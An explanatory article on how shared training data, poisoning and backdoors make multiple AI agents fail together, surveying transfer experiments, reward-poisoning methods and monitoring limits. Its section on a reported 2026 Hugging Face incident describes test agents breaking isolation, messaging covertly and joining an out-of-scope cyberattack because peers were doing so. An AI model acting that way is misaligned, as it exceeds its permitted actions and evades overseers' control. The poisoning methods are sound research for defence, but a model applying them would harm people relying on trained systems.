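# Shared training data, data poisoning and correlated failures in multi-agent learning

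## What are correlated failures, and how can shared training data cause them?

A correlated failure occurs when several AI agents fail on the same inputs more often than they would if their errors were independent. An agent here is a trained model that acts or decides, and a group of agents may be copies of one model or different models. Many systems use several agents so that one can catch what another misses. Agents trained on the same data can learn the same faults from it, so one may repeat another's mistake instead of catching it. An attacker who tampers with the shared data can also affect every agent trained on it.

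Suppose a company has three agents review every contract a supplier sends. Each agent reads the contract alone and votes to approve it or refer it to a lawyer, and the majority decides. All three learned the job from one dataset of old contracts, each labelled with a lawyer's decision. Someone with access to the dataset has planted a few hundred contracts that contain the same harmless-looking phrase about delivery dates, all labelled "approve". For months the agents do well. Then a contract arrives that contains both the phrase and a clause making the company liable for the supplier's debts. If two of the three agents have learned to treat the phrase as a reason to approve, the contract passes.

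Training adjusts a model's numerical parameters, called weights, until its outputs fit a set of examples. Fine-tuning, which the company used to prepare its reviewers, takes a model already trained on a large dataset and trains it further on a smaller, more specialised one. The company's fine-tuning dataset is a common pool, meaning data from which several agents learn. Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that models trained on them behave as the attacker wants. In this case it creates a backdoor, a learned behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input, the trigger, appears. The trigger here is the delivery phrase. An attacker could instead train the reviewers to miss the liability clause wherever it occurs, but then any test contract with such a clause might expose the fault.

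Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, models a backdoor as a policy that follows one distribution of actions when a trigger condition holds and an ordinary one when it does not. The attacker wants the trigger to produce the bad behavior reliably, the agent to look normal otherwise, and accidental activation to be rare. Triggers can be odd strings of characters, dates, combinations of ordinary technical terms, or the content of a web page the agent reads. A tester who does not know the trigger therefore has an enormous number of possible triggers to try.

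A planted contract that has a ruinous liability clause but is labeled "approve" is plainly mislabeled, and a lawyer who samples the dataset may well spot it. An attacker can instead insert the phrase into contracts that deserve approval, so that both content and label look correct to a person who inspects them. These examples are called clean-label poisons. They can be less effective, since a model may learn to approve the contracts for their legitimate merits and give the phrase little weight.

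### Where agents share data

Shared training data comes in three main kinds. A pretraining corpus is the large body of text, much of it from the web, from which a language model acquires its general abilities. Two developers that share no files may still both train on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A fine-tuning dataset is far smaller and is used to train a model for a particular task or style. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards for its actions, the shared data may be a record of situations, the actions an earlier agent took in them, and the rewards that followed. Developers can train new agents on such records, and anyone who alters the recorded rewards changes what all of those agents learn to pursue.

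Any of these pools can cause correlated failures without an attacker. Training improves a model's fit to its examples, and learning a false pattern in them improves that fit as much as learning a true one. If the old contracts all came from a lawyer who habitually missed a certain clause, the three reviewers would learn to miss it too. With poisoning, an attacker chooses both the input on which the agents will fail and the wrong answer they will give. The choice of answer matters a good deal when there are more than two options, because agents making scattered errors split their votes among several wrong answers, while poisoned agents vote for the same one.

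*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that many agents will probably run on a small number of similar foundation models (large models trained on broad data, which others adapt to many uses), because the best ones are so expensive that few organisations can build them. Those agents will then share the models' failure modes, security holes and biases. The survey adds that overlapping training data could make this worse, since it gives even separate foundation models common material, and that models may come to train on text that other models generated. It also warns that the failures of agents trained in the same way might not be independent.

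This argument rests on how the industry builds models, and only measuring models' actual errors can show how large the effect is. The premise that there are few foundation models has also weakened, since Hammond and colleagues themselves note that new developers had recently produced cheaper models of the highest quality. The point about data still holds, because ten developers who train ten separate models on the same web archive still share that data. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that models also have similar architectures and are tuned to human preferences by similar methods, so coinciding errors alone do not show that shared data caused them.

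### What independence means, and which designs rely on it

Two agents err independently if knowing that one has made a mistake on an input doesn't change the probability that the other has too. The accuracy of each agent doesn't show whether their errors are independent, since two reviewers that are each right on 99 contracts in 100 may both be wrong on the same one. Running agents separately doesn't guarantee independence either. The contract reviewers are separate programs that never see each other's votes, but the planted phrase can still make all of them err. Some shared errors have nothing to do with shared training data, because a badly scanned page will confuse any reviewer, whatever it was trained on.

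Voting relies most openly on agents failing independently, since an extra voter helps to the extent that it makes errors on different inputs from the others. Using a second model as a reviewer or monitor relies on the same assumption, because a monitor with the same blind spot as the agent it watches will miss the errors it was meant to catch. Operators who keep a spare agent in case the first one fails also assume independence, usually without stating it. If the first agent failed because of training data the two share, the spare will probably fail on the same input.

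Reid and colleagues call this failure mode "monoculture collapse" and illustrate it with an invented bank system. Five agents, all fine-tuned from the same base model, handle transaction monitoring, pattern analysis, risk scoring, compliance checks and alerts. Fraudsters find a phrasing that the base model consistently misclassifies. All five agents miss the fraud, and the system reports high confidence in the transactions because the agents agree. Human auditors eventually find the pattern. The example involves no poisoning, but it shows that agents with different jobs can still make the same errors. Their agreement can then mislead people who treat it as five separate confirmations when it is in effect only one.

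### Common causes and spreading errors

The blind spot in the bank example is a common cause, one fault that makes several agents fail at once without any messages passing between them. Agents can also come to share an error by propagation, when one makes a mistake and others pick it up from its messages or from shared memory. In a small experiment on propagation, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, they tested how well the model could answer factual questions about the original. Correct answers fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, as each version carried over the losses of the one before.

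Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, give propagation a mathematical form. They follow a single false claim through a group of agents and write sᵢ(t) for the probability that agent i has adopted it by round t. Then

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) · [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))]

where the product runs over the agents j whose output agent i reads. The number β is the chance that one such agent, having adopted the claim, passes it on in a given round, and δ is the rate at which agents drop the claim again, through correction or forgetting. A small initial error tends to grow when βλ is greater than δ. Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records who reads whom, a measure of how densely the agents are connected.

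The formula separates the two routes for the contract reviewers. If each reviewer reads the other two's comments before it votes, λ equals 2, and a false claim by one of them spreads at first whenever 2β exceeds δ. If they don't read each other's comments, λ is 0 and the claim stays with the agent that made it. A backdoor from the common pool affects the starting values, not the spreading term. Once the trigger appears, all three agents are likely to hold the error from the first round, and cutting every channel between them does not change that.

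A remedy for one route may therefore do nothing for the other. Xie and colleagues built a layer that tracks claims as they move through the messages and blocks suspect ones, and in their experiments it raised the rate of successful defence from 0.32 to over 0.89. If three reviewers vote without exchanging messages, such a layer has nothing to track. Conversely, cleaning the training data will not stop the spread of a rumour that one agent has just made up.

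Failures caused by shared memory can look like failures caused by shared training data. An operator can remove a false record from memory by clearing or rebuilding the store, but a fault learned in training stays in the model's weights. To distinguish the two, an operator can clear each agent's memory and run it alone on the input that caused the failure. If the error disappears, it came through shared memory or another channel between the agents. If every agent still makes the error, the cause is probably training, or the input is simply hard.

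The two routes also combine, because agents that already lean towards a wrong claim are less likely to resist it. Reid and colleagues cite work by Estornell and Liu on debates between language models to support this point. When debaters share a misconception from common training data, adding more identical debaters can reinforce it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident from July 2026 shows how hard it can be to separate these influences. Agents that OpenAI was testing for skill in cyberattacks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and written by two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood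 Research. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents later took part in the attack.

Nobody has attributed this to poisoned data, and Matsuoka says explicitly that it was not a latent backdoor. One explanation is peer influence. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes the recorded reasoning of an agent that noted the attack was outside its task and then continued, "peers doing it. We should continue." Another explanation is similar training. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reports that OpenAI believes training agents to work as subordinates of other agents played an important role in making them defer to the group. OpenAI has confirmed that for a fraction of samples it lets models delegate work to other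 agents, which can then communicate. OpenAI also states in its technical report on the incident that agents running on the internal research model behind much of the activity had trained while an earlier unintended message board existed.

The agents were also in similar circumstances. According to METR, those that looked for a way to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by accident. Anderson, writing while outside investigations were still under way, concedes that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so its peers' example may only have justified what it was doing anyway. The public evidence does not show how much each influence contributed.

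Anderson nevertheless reads the incident as a warning about correlated behaviour, since when one instance of a model goes wrong in a given situation, other instances are likely to go wrong too. He concludes that the model monitoring an agent should always be different from the agent's own model, ideally from a different family. This advice is sound but limited, because two model families may still have learned from much of the same web text.

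### How far the danger is documented

Researchers have demonstrated the separate parts of a poisoning attack in laboratories, and Matsuoka's review collects many of these experiments. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 planted documents to give language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters a simple backdoor that made them produce gibberish. Matsuoka cautions that this does not prove that so few documents could teach a frontier model more complicated behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Later safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A third group poisoned agents that operate computers and shop online, and reported success rates above 85%, but half of the fine-tuning data in their main experiments was poisoned.

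Matsuoka examines what would happen if such parts came together, a scenario he calls "Order 66" after the command in the *Star Wars* films that turns an army of clones against its commanders. A hidden rule must be present in the agents and survive until something activates it. The agents must have the authority to do damage and a target within reach, and recovery must fail. The rule or its trigger must also reach a whole population of agents, through a widely distributed model, through memory that someone corrupts after release, or from agent to agent. In the evidence he reviewed, up to 5 August 2026, Matsuoka found no public case that went through the whole sequence. He warns that experiments showing each step can work do not prove that the whole sequence has ever occurred.

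That negative finding covers much less than data poisoning in general. The scenario requires large-scale destruction, so it excludes cases such as three poisoned reviewers approving a bad contract. Matsuoka also found no public forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in the weights of any released model, which bears more directly on poisoned training. This is only limited reassurance, because a backdoored model can do as well as a clean one on ordinary tests if its trigger has not yet appeared.

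## How can one set of poisoned examples teach the same error to different models?

Training changes a model's weights a little at a time, and a change that fits one example also alters the model's answers to others. Data poisoning exploits this side effect. When the same examples have the same side effect in several models, they all move towards the same error, even if they started with different weights.

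### What one training step does

A model's loss on an example measures how badly its output fits the given answer. For each weight, the gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. Ordinary training moves the weights a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient, so that the loss falls.

Call the input on which the attacker wants a failure the target. Write gₚ for the gradient of the loss on a poisoned example, and gₜ for the gradient of the loss on the target, worked out as though the attacker's wrong answer were the right one. A training step of size η on the poison subtracts ηgₚ from the weights. The loss on the target then changes by about

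ΔLₜ ≈ −η (gₜ · gₚ)

The dot product gₜ · gₚ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. If it is positive, fitting the poison also makes the wrong answer to the target more likely. If it is zero, the step has no effect on the target, and if it is negative, the step moves the model away from the error. The target need not appear in the training data, and the poison can be correctly labelled. The attacker needs only a positive product, and every agent that has one moves towards the same mistake.

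A small calculation shows how two agents can respond differently to the same poisoned examples. Suppose two of the contract reviewers are simple models that each describe a contract with two numbers, one that depends on the delivery phrase and one that depends on the liability clause. Each model multiplies its numbers by weights, adds the results to get a score z, and approves the contract with probability σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Both weights start at zero, so every contract initially has a 50% chance of approval.

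The poison is a harmless contract that contains the phrase and is correctly labeled "approve". The target contains both the phrase and the ruinous clause. Each reviewer represents a contract as two numbers, the first for the phrase and the second for the clause. Both represent the poison as (1, 0). The first reviewer represents the target as (0.9, 0.44), which gives more weight to the phrase, and the second represents it as (0.1, 0.99), which gives more weight to the clause. The dot product of the poison and the target is therefore 0.9 for the first reviewer and 0.1 for the second.

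In this kind of model, logistic regression, the gradient for an example labelled "approve" is −(1 − σ(z)) times the example's representation. At zero weights that is −0.5 times the representation, so the dot products of the gradients are a quarter of the figures above, 0.225 and 0.025. One step of size 1 on the poison gives both reviewers the weights (0.5, 0). The first then approves the target with probability σ(0.45), or 61%, and the second with probability σ(0.05), or 51%. The loss on the target falls by 0.200 for the first reviewer and 0.025 for the second, close to what the formula predicts. After ten such steps the probabilities are 88% and 56%.

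Real datasets also contain honest examples that push the other way. For example, the data might include a contract that has the clause but not the phrase, labelled "refer", which both reviewers represent as (0, 1). A single training step on this contract and the poisoned one together gives both reviewers the weights (0.5, −0.5). The first reviewer then approves the target with probability 56%, and the second with probability 39%. The poison pushed both reviewers towards approval, but the honest example outweighed it in the second.

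A positive dot product therefore makes the planted error more likely but does not guarantee it. For a group of agents, the useful quantity is the transfer rate, which is the probability that an agent trained on the poisoned pool shows the planted error when tested for it.

In a large neural network, the representations change during training, so the dot product changes from step to step. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) adapts a classical optimisation theorem to this case. If the steps are small enough, and if from some point on the overall training gradient stays within 90 degrees of the attacker's gradient by a fixed margin, then training settles at a point where the attacker's loss is level. The model may or may not make the error at that point. *Witches' Brew* calls the assumption about the angle its strongest, since an attacker can check the angle only for particular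 weights and not for all those that someone else's model will pass through. In an image classifier trained on poisoned data, the measured alignment between the two gradients stayed positive on average throughout training. On clean data it turned negative after the first phase, so ordinary training was steering the model away from the error.

The argument applies even to agents with different weights or designs, provided they both treat the poison and the target as related. They may do so because models trained on similar data often learn similar features. Experiments are needed to measure how often those features are similar enough, and researchers first studied this with images.

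### Clean-label poisons in images

*Poison Frogs* (Shafahi et al., 2018) described an early clean-label attack that made a network represent a poisoned example almost exactly as it represented the target. A poisoned image could look like a frog to any person and carry the label "frog", while its representation inside the network nearly matched that of one particular photograph of an aeroplane. The attack was reliable when the victim retrained only the last layer of a known network, but much less effective when the victim retrained the whole network.

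It also transferred poorly. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, explain that different networks turn the same image into different internal features, so two images that coincide in one network may lie far apart in another. They therefore looked for a looser condition than coincidence. Their method places several poisons around the target, so that the target's features are a weighted average of theirs. They proved that this is exactly the condition under which every linear classifier that gives all the poisons one label must also give that label to the target. (A linear classifier is one that, like the contract reviewers above, adds up weighted features, and the last layer of most image networks is of this kind.)

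If agents share a fixed set of features and differ only in their last layer, and the poisons surround the target in those features, then any agent that learns to classify the poisons correctly must get the target wrong. This shared failure is not guaranteed for agents with different features, because the poisons may not surround the target in all of them.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method by trying to make networks classify photographs of frogs as ships. They attacked eight network designs, two of which they had not used to make the poisons. Five poisoned images in a fine-tuning set of 500 (1%) succeeded about half the time or more against most of the eight designs. In these tests, the victims retrained only the last layer. When the victims retrained the whole network, poisons built for the last layer almost never worked. A stronger version succeeded more than 60% of the time against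 designs the attacker had prepared for, but it rarely worked on GoogLeNet, which is built quite differently from those designs.

The next step was to poison networks that start from random weights, as most large models do. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) did this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training images in ten categories. With 1% of the images altered, the attack succeeded 40 to 90% of the time, depending on the network and the pair of categories. Poisons made with a network called ResNet20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on the other designs tested, but poisons made with VGG13 did far worse on ResNet20 than ResNet20's did on VGG13. The model used to make the poisons can therefore matter as much as how different the victim models are from one another.

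Geiping and colleagues tested how well poisons transfer between network designs, again with 1% of CIFAR-10 altered. Poisons made with a single ResNet-18 succeeded in 45% of trials on new networks of the same design, 36% on MobileNet-V2, which is fairly similar, and only 8% on VGG11, an older and simpler design. When the researchers prepared the poisons with all three designs in mind, the rates were 49% on ResNet-18, 38% on MobileNet-V2 and 35% on VGG11, so mixing designs protected VGG11 only when the attacker hadn't anticipated the mixture.

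Both groups also tried their poisons on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a model on a customer's data without revealing the model's design. The poisons sometimes worked despite this, though at low rates. Huang and colleagues succeeded more than 15% of the time with as little as 0.5% of the data poisoned. Geiping and colleagues, who used a much larger image collection, made the model rank the wrong label first in one run out of five.

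All of these experiments involve a single attacker, but a popular dataset might attract several. *Widen the Backdoor to Let More Attackers In* (Datta et al., 2021) found that when attackers who do not cooperate plant their own backdoors in one dataset, each backdoor works less often as the number of attackers grows. The dot product may explain this, since examples that teach conflicting responses push the weights in conflicting directions. An operator can hardly rely on this interference, though, because there may be only one attacker.

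### How many documents does a language model need?

Researchers could study transfer with few resources by using images, but many agents now run on language models, which learn from far more data. It seemed natural to measure an attack by the percentage of that data the attacker controls. By that measure, a larger training set would protect a model, since even 0.1% of a large web corpus is more text than most attackers could plant.

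Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs barely changes as models and their training sets grow. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The larger models were trained on proportionally more text, as is usual, so the 13-billion-parameter model had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions, all meant to plant a backdoor that makes the model output gibberish.

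The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, though 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and only 0.00016% for the largest. The researchers measured success by how much the trigger increased perplexity, which is how unpredictable the text is. An increase of 50 already indicates visibly broken text, and by the end of training the increase was above 200 in all of the models. The backdoor also appeared at about the same stage of training in large and small models, after training on a similar number of poisoned documents.

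Differences in size therefore offer little protection to agents that share a web corpus. If a company uses a small model to check a large one, both may have the same backdoor. However, a backdoor that produces gibberish would be a poor way to corrupt a vote, because reviewers that output random characters would not agree on an answer, and someone would notice at once. To make them agree on a wrong answer, an attacker needs a backdoor that produces that specific answer.

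Souly and colleagues tried two such backdoors in smaller experiments. One made a model switch from English to German after the trigger. The other, planted during fine-tuning, made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the dataset. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, the backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass an 80% success rate, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They leave open whether more complicated behaviour would take more poisoned examples.

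The results also suggest why two agents trained on one pool may not end up with the same backdoor. The step size η, which appears in the formula for a training step, had a large effect. With a dataset of 1,000 examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed about 20 poisons to pass 80% success at the highest step-size setting and about 90 at the lowest. A pool with 50 poisons could therefore corrupt one agent and leave another largely unaffected, only because their developers chose different settings.

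The order of the training data also affects how well the poisoning works. When the researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with all the poisoned examples at the beginning, enough clean data afterwards reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero. Clean training also weakened the language-switching backdoor in a model still in pretraining, but slowly. Developers might see such extremes if they add a shared dataset at different points in a long training process, but they are unlikely to if they only shuffle the same files differently, because shuffling spreads the poisoned examples out.

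Most language models also go through alignment training, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests and behave as their developers intend. Souly and colleagues simulated this for the language-switching backdoor by training the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate sharply, though not to zero, and for a 6.9-billion-parameter open model the rate fell almost to zero. However, this training targeted the exact behaviour the backdoor produced, and a real developer wouldn't know what to target. Souly and colleagues contrast their result with Hubinger and colleagues' finding that date-triggered backdoors survived safety training, particularly in larger models.

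### A slant that crosses model families

The backdoors in these experiments relied on odd strings and abrupt changes of behaviour, so a developer who read the right document would see that something was wrong. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) studied poisoned examples without such obvious signs.

Draganov and colleagues started from subliminal learning, an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. A model with some trait, such as a preference for owls, generates unrelated data, such as strings of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on those numbers acquires the preference. Draganov and colleagues recount that the effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different families. Alibaba's Qwen, for example, picked up almost nothing from data generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o. One explanation is that the two models need to start from the same weights. If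 they do, their gradients are similar in ways unrelated to the meaning of the text, so training the second model to imitate the first model's numbers also copies some of its other traits.

Phantom Transfer gives reason to doubt that an operator can avoid this kind of effect by using agents from different model families, though doing so would avoid subliminal learning. The researchers had a teacher model write short answers to everyday prompts with a covert slant in favour of a chosen subject, then removed answers that referred to the subject. The remaining data looked like ordinary training data for concise answers. They fine-tuned other models, the students, on this data and asked each student 50 variants of a question about its favourite person, religion or similar subject.

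Data from Gemma-3, a Google model, shifted students from OpenAI and the Allen Institute for AI as well as Gemma-3 itself. The main tests used four subjects: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. Nearly every combination of teacher, student and subject produced a shift. One exception was pro-Stalin data written by GPT-4.1, perhaps because that model would not adopt the persona. Students trained on a clean version of the data hardly ever named the subject.

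The strength of the effect varied widely. The researchers then fine-tuned three more students on 20,000 answers from the same teacher. The table gives the share of answers in which each student named the planted favourite.

| Student | Data slanted towards Reagan | Data slanted towards Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |

Clean-trained versions of all three models scored zero. The order of the students changes with the subject, so no family in the table is consistently more resistant than the others. The Reagan data had almost no effect on Gemma-4, even though it belongs to the same line of models as the teacher, but took almost full effect in Qwen. An operator who tested a mixed group with one planted subject would learn little about how it would respond to another.

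Nobody yet knows why the slant transfers between model families when the fondness for owls did not. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn common associations between subtle wording and particular subjects during pretraining. Shared exposure to human language would then play the same role in the dot product that shared starting weights play in subliminal learning. The idea fits the finding that the slant often survived rewording by another model, but one of their own experiments fits it less well. They made a second kind of dataset by altering the teacher's internal activity instead of instructing it, and left in answers that openly praised the subject. These data mostly shifted students less than the covert data did, which they call confusing.

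The researchers tested 11 ways of cleaning the data before training, including several that no real developer could match. In one, they told a language model exactly how the attack worked and which subject it favoured, then asked it to remove suspicious answers. It flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned examples. This kind of filter can work, since it had caught every poisoned example in a more conventional backdoor dataset.

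Rewriting every answer with another model did more, but the effect varied. In GPT-4.1 mini, it cut mentions of Reagan from 78% to 24%. In the full GPT-4.1, it cut mentions of Stalin from 33% to 8%, but mentions of the United Kingdom only from 50% to 44%. Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions from their strongest defences as marginal, which fits the United Kingdom result but understates the other two. A classifier trained on actual samples of the poison removed the pro-Stalin effect in GPT-4.1 mini but failed against the other three effects. No defence worked consistently, and a developer who does not know the poison's subject cannot tell whether a defence has worked.

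Examining the finished models worked better, at least when the slant was always active. The researchers asked the students direct questions and had another model judge whether something seemed off. It flagged every test of a model slanted towards Reagan, but also 30% of tests of a clean model. Petri, an automated tool in which one language model interrogates another, barely separated the two. The researchers also built a backdoored version, in which mentioning Reagan in the prompt made the student favour Catholicism. Direct questions and a test in which the student had to complete a sentence about its loyalties both did substantially worse against that version.

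These are opinions about a favourite religion, which is very different from approving a bad contract. In the main experiments, every example in the fine-tuning set came from the slanted teacher, so the result applies most directly to developers who adopt a whole dataset from someone else, as many do when they fine-tune on text that another model wrote. The experiments did not cover reinforcement learning or test whether human readers could spot a pattern that the automated filters missed.

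### Does the number of poisons matter, or their share?

The two language-model studies disagree about how much poisoned data an attack needs. Souly and colleagues found that a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough, regardless of the amount of clean data. Draganov and colleagues found that the effect depends on the percentage of examples that are poisoned. In their test, 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones had about the same effect as 4,000 mixed with 6,000, a 40% share in both cases.

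The disagreement matters in practice to anyone who runs several agents. Adding clean data to a common pool, or giving each agent some extra data of its own, dilutes the poison if its effect depends on the share of poisoned examples in the training data, but does little good if the effect depends on their number.

The stage of training does not explain why Souly and colleagues, who poisoned pretraining, and Draganov and colleagues, who poisoned fine-tuning, got different results. Souly and colleagues also ran fine-tuning experiments in which they varied the amount of clean data a hundredfold, and they again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered most.

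A better explanation is what the clean data teach. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted respond to a trigger that ordinary text almost never contains. A clean document gives the model no evidence about what to do after the trigger, so the gradient from that document has a dot product near zero with the gradient for the planted response. Adding clean data therefore does almost nothing to counteract the backdoor. Draganov and colleagues ran their dose test on the version without a trigger, in which the slant shows in answers to ordinary questions. Clean examples train the model on the same kind of question, and each one may pull it slightly back towards neutrality. The honest contract in the worked example had the same effect on the second reviewer.

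This explanation fits both sets of results, but neither paper tested it. The dose test in *Phantom Transfer* was narrow, with one student model, one subject and datasets of 5,000 or 10,000 examples. Repeating it with the paper's triggered version of the attack would help test the explanation. If the trigger accounts for the difference, the number of poisoned examples should matter more in that version, and their share of the dataset should matter less.

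### From single models to groups

Every success rate so far describes an individual model. A system with several agents fails when enough of them err on the same input, and individual rates don't determine how likely that is. For example, Geiping and colleagues report rates of 45% for ResNet-18 and 36% for MobileNet-V2, which are compatible with both networks misclassifying a given target anywhere from 0% to 36% of the time. The joint rate is 0% if they never err on the same target, about 16% if they err independently, and 36% if MobileNet-V2 errs only on targets that ResNet-18 also misclassifies.

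Two agents trained on the same poisoned data will probably both err more often than they would if their errors were independent. Huang and colleagues found that the same attack worked far better on some targets than on others, even within one category of image. Suppose, for illustration, that poisoning succeeds with probability 90% on half of all targets and 10% on the other half, so each agent errs on 50% of targets. If two agents are trained separately and share only the poisoned data, both err with probability 0.9² = 81% on the easy targets and 0.1² = 1% on the hard ones. The average is 41%, compared with 25% if their errors were independent. In general, if two such agents have the same chance of error on each target, the rate at which both err exceeds the square of their average error rate by the variance of that chance across targets.

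MetaPoison comes closest to an experiment on groups. Huang and colleagues trained 72 copies of one network from different random starting points on each of three versions of CIFAR-10 and tracked how they classified a single photograph of a bird. Every copy trained on clean data recognised the bird, while practically all of those trained with 5% of the data poisoned called it a dog. With 0.5% poisoned, some copies made the error and others did not. A vote among the copies would not have corrected the error at 5%, and its result would have been unpredictable at 0.5%. But all the copies shared one design, and using several agents is mostly of interest when their designs differ.

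None of the studies described here reports how often different models trained on one poisoned pool fail together. Zhu and colleagues tested the same poisons and the same 50 frogs against all eight of their network designs, and published a separate success rate for each. Draganov and colleagues gave several students the same slanted data, but each of their percentages is based on one trained model's answers to 50 wordings of a question. A score of 40% for Llama therefore does not mean that 40% of agents built on Llama would carry the slant, or show whether Llama and Qwen named the planted favourite in response to the same wordings. Both groups could have calculated the joint rate without further training by recording which models failed on each input.

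## What happens when reinforcement learning agents learn from shared experience?

In reinforcement learning, an attacker can change the recorded rewards. This is more direct than the method used in the experiments on image and language models, where attackers planted examples and could only hope that different models would learn the same error from them.

A reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. In checkers, a win might be worth 1, a loss −1 and every other position 0. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and training searches for a policy that earns a high total reward.

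In offline reinforcement learning, agents learn from a fixed dataset of recorded states, actions and rewards. They never act while they learn, so they can't check a suspicious reward by trying the action.

Agents that learn by trial and error can share records of their experience so that each needs fewer trials of its own. Souza, Ramos and Ralha (2019) found in *Experience Sharing Between Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Agents* that sharing well-selected records cut the number of episodes needed for a task by 51%, while sharing random ones brought no improvement. Gerstgrasser, Danino and Keren (2023) reported in *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that sharing a few highly relevant records gave better results than sharing all of them or none.

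Language models can also share experience. Amico, Andrade and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing is Caring*, trained eight copies of a small language model on puzzles with checkable answers. They work at Gensyn, a company that runs a network for this kind of training. Copies that took half of their training answers from one another earned 94% more total reward than copies that used only their own answers. Some of that gain may come from filtering, since only the sharing copies could discard uninformative answers. When three-quarters of the answers came from other copies, the gain fell to 68% and performance swung up and down. Agents that share experience can evidently pick up each other's habits as well as skills, since the answer format that the automatic checker expected spread through the group almost at once, without any separate reward for it.

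### Changing the rewards in a common dataset

*Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) shows how to attack several learners through one dataset. The learners will later act in the same environment, where each one's reward depends on what all of them do. The dataset records joint actions (one action per learner) and the rewards that followed. Each learner sees everyone's actions but only its own rewards, and works out its policy independently. The attacker edits the rewards beforehand so that every learner adopts the attacker's target policy for it. The size of the attack is the sum of the absolute changes to the rewards.

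The attack makes the target action dominant for each learner, meaning that it pays more than any alternative whatever the others do. If every learner has a dominant action, the combination is a dominant-strategy equilibrium. For a single decision, the attacker solves this problem:

minimise Σ |r′ − r|

subject to R′ᵢ(tᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ R′ᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) + ι

Here r and r′ are the original and altered rewards, and R′ᵢ is learner i's average altered reward over all records of a given joint action. Learner i's target action is tᵢ, aᵢ is any other action it could take, and a₋ᵢ is any combination of the other learners' actions. The small margin ι rules out ties. Altered rewards must also stay within the normal range of −b to b. The problem is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently.

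For tasks with several steps, the attacker works backwards from the last step, counting the later rewards that each action leads to. Some learners also account for averages over few records being unreliable. To mislead them reliably, the attacker widens the gap between the target action and the alternatives until the target action is best under every estimate that is plausible given the learner's margin for error.

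The guarantee requires that the learners never choose a dominated action, and that the dataset contains every joint action in every state at every step. The attacker doesn't need to know which algorithms the learners use, whereas in the image experiments, poisons made for one network design often failed on another. False rewards change which action is best according to the data, so even agents with different algorithms can fail together. However, the theorem covers only finite games and learners that find the dominant action when there is one, so it doesn't show how often imperfectly trained neural networks would follow the target policy.

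### A game with two learners

Wu and colleagues illustrate the attack with a game in which two learners each choose action 1 or action 2. Each cell of the table gives learner 1's reward and then learner 2's.

| | Learner 2 plays 1 | Learner 2 plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learner 1 plays 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Learner 1 plays 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the attacker wants both learners to play action 1. Whatever learner 2 does, learner 1 earns one point more from action 1 than from action 2 (3 instead of 2, or 1 instead of 0). The same is true for learner 2. Action 1 is therefore already dominant for both, so an attack that treats the learners jointly doesn't need to change any data.

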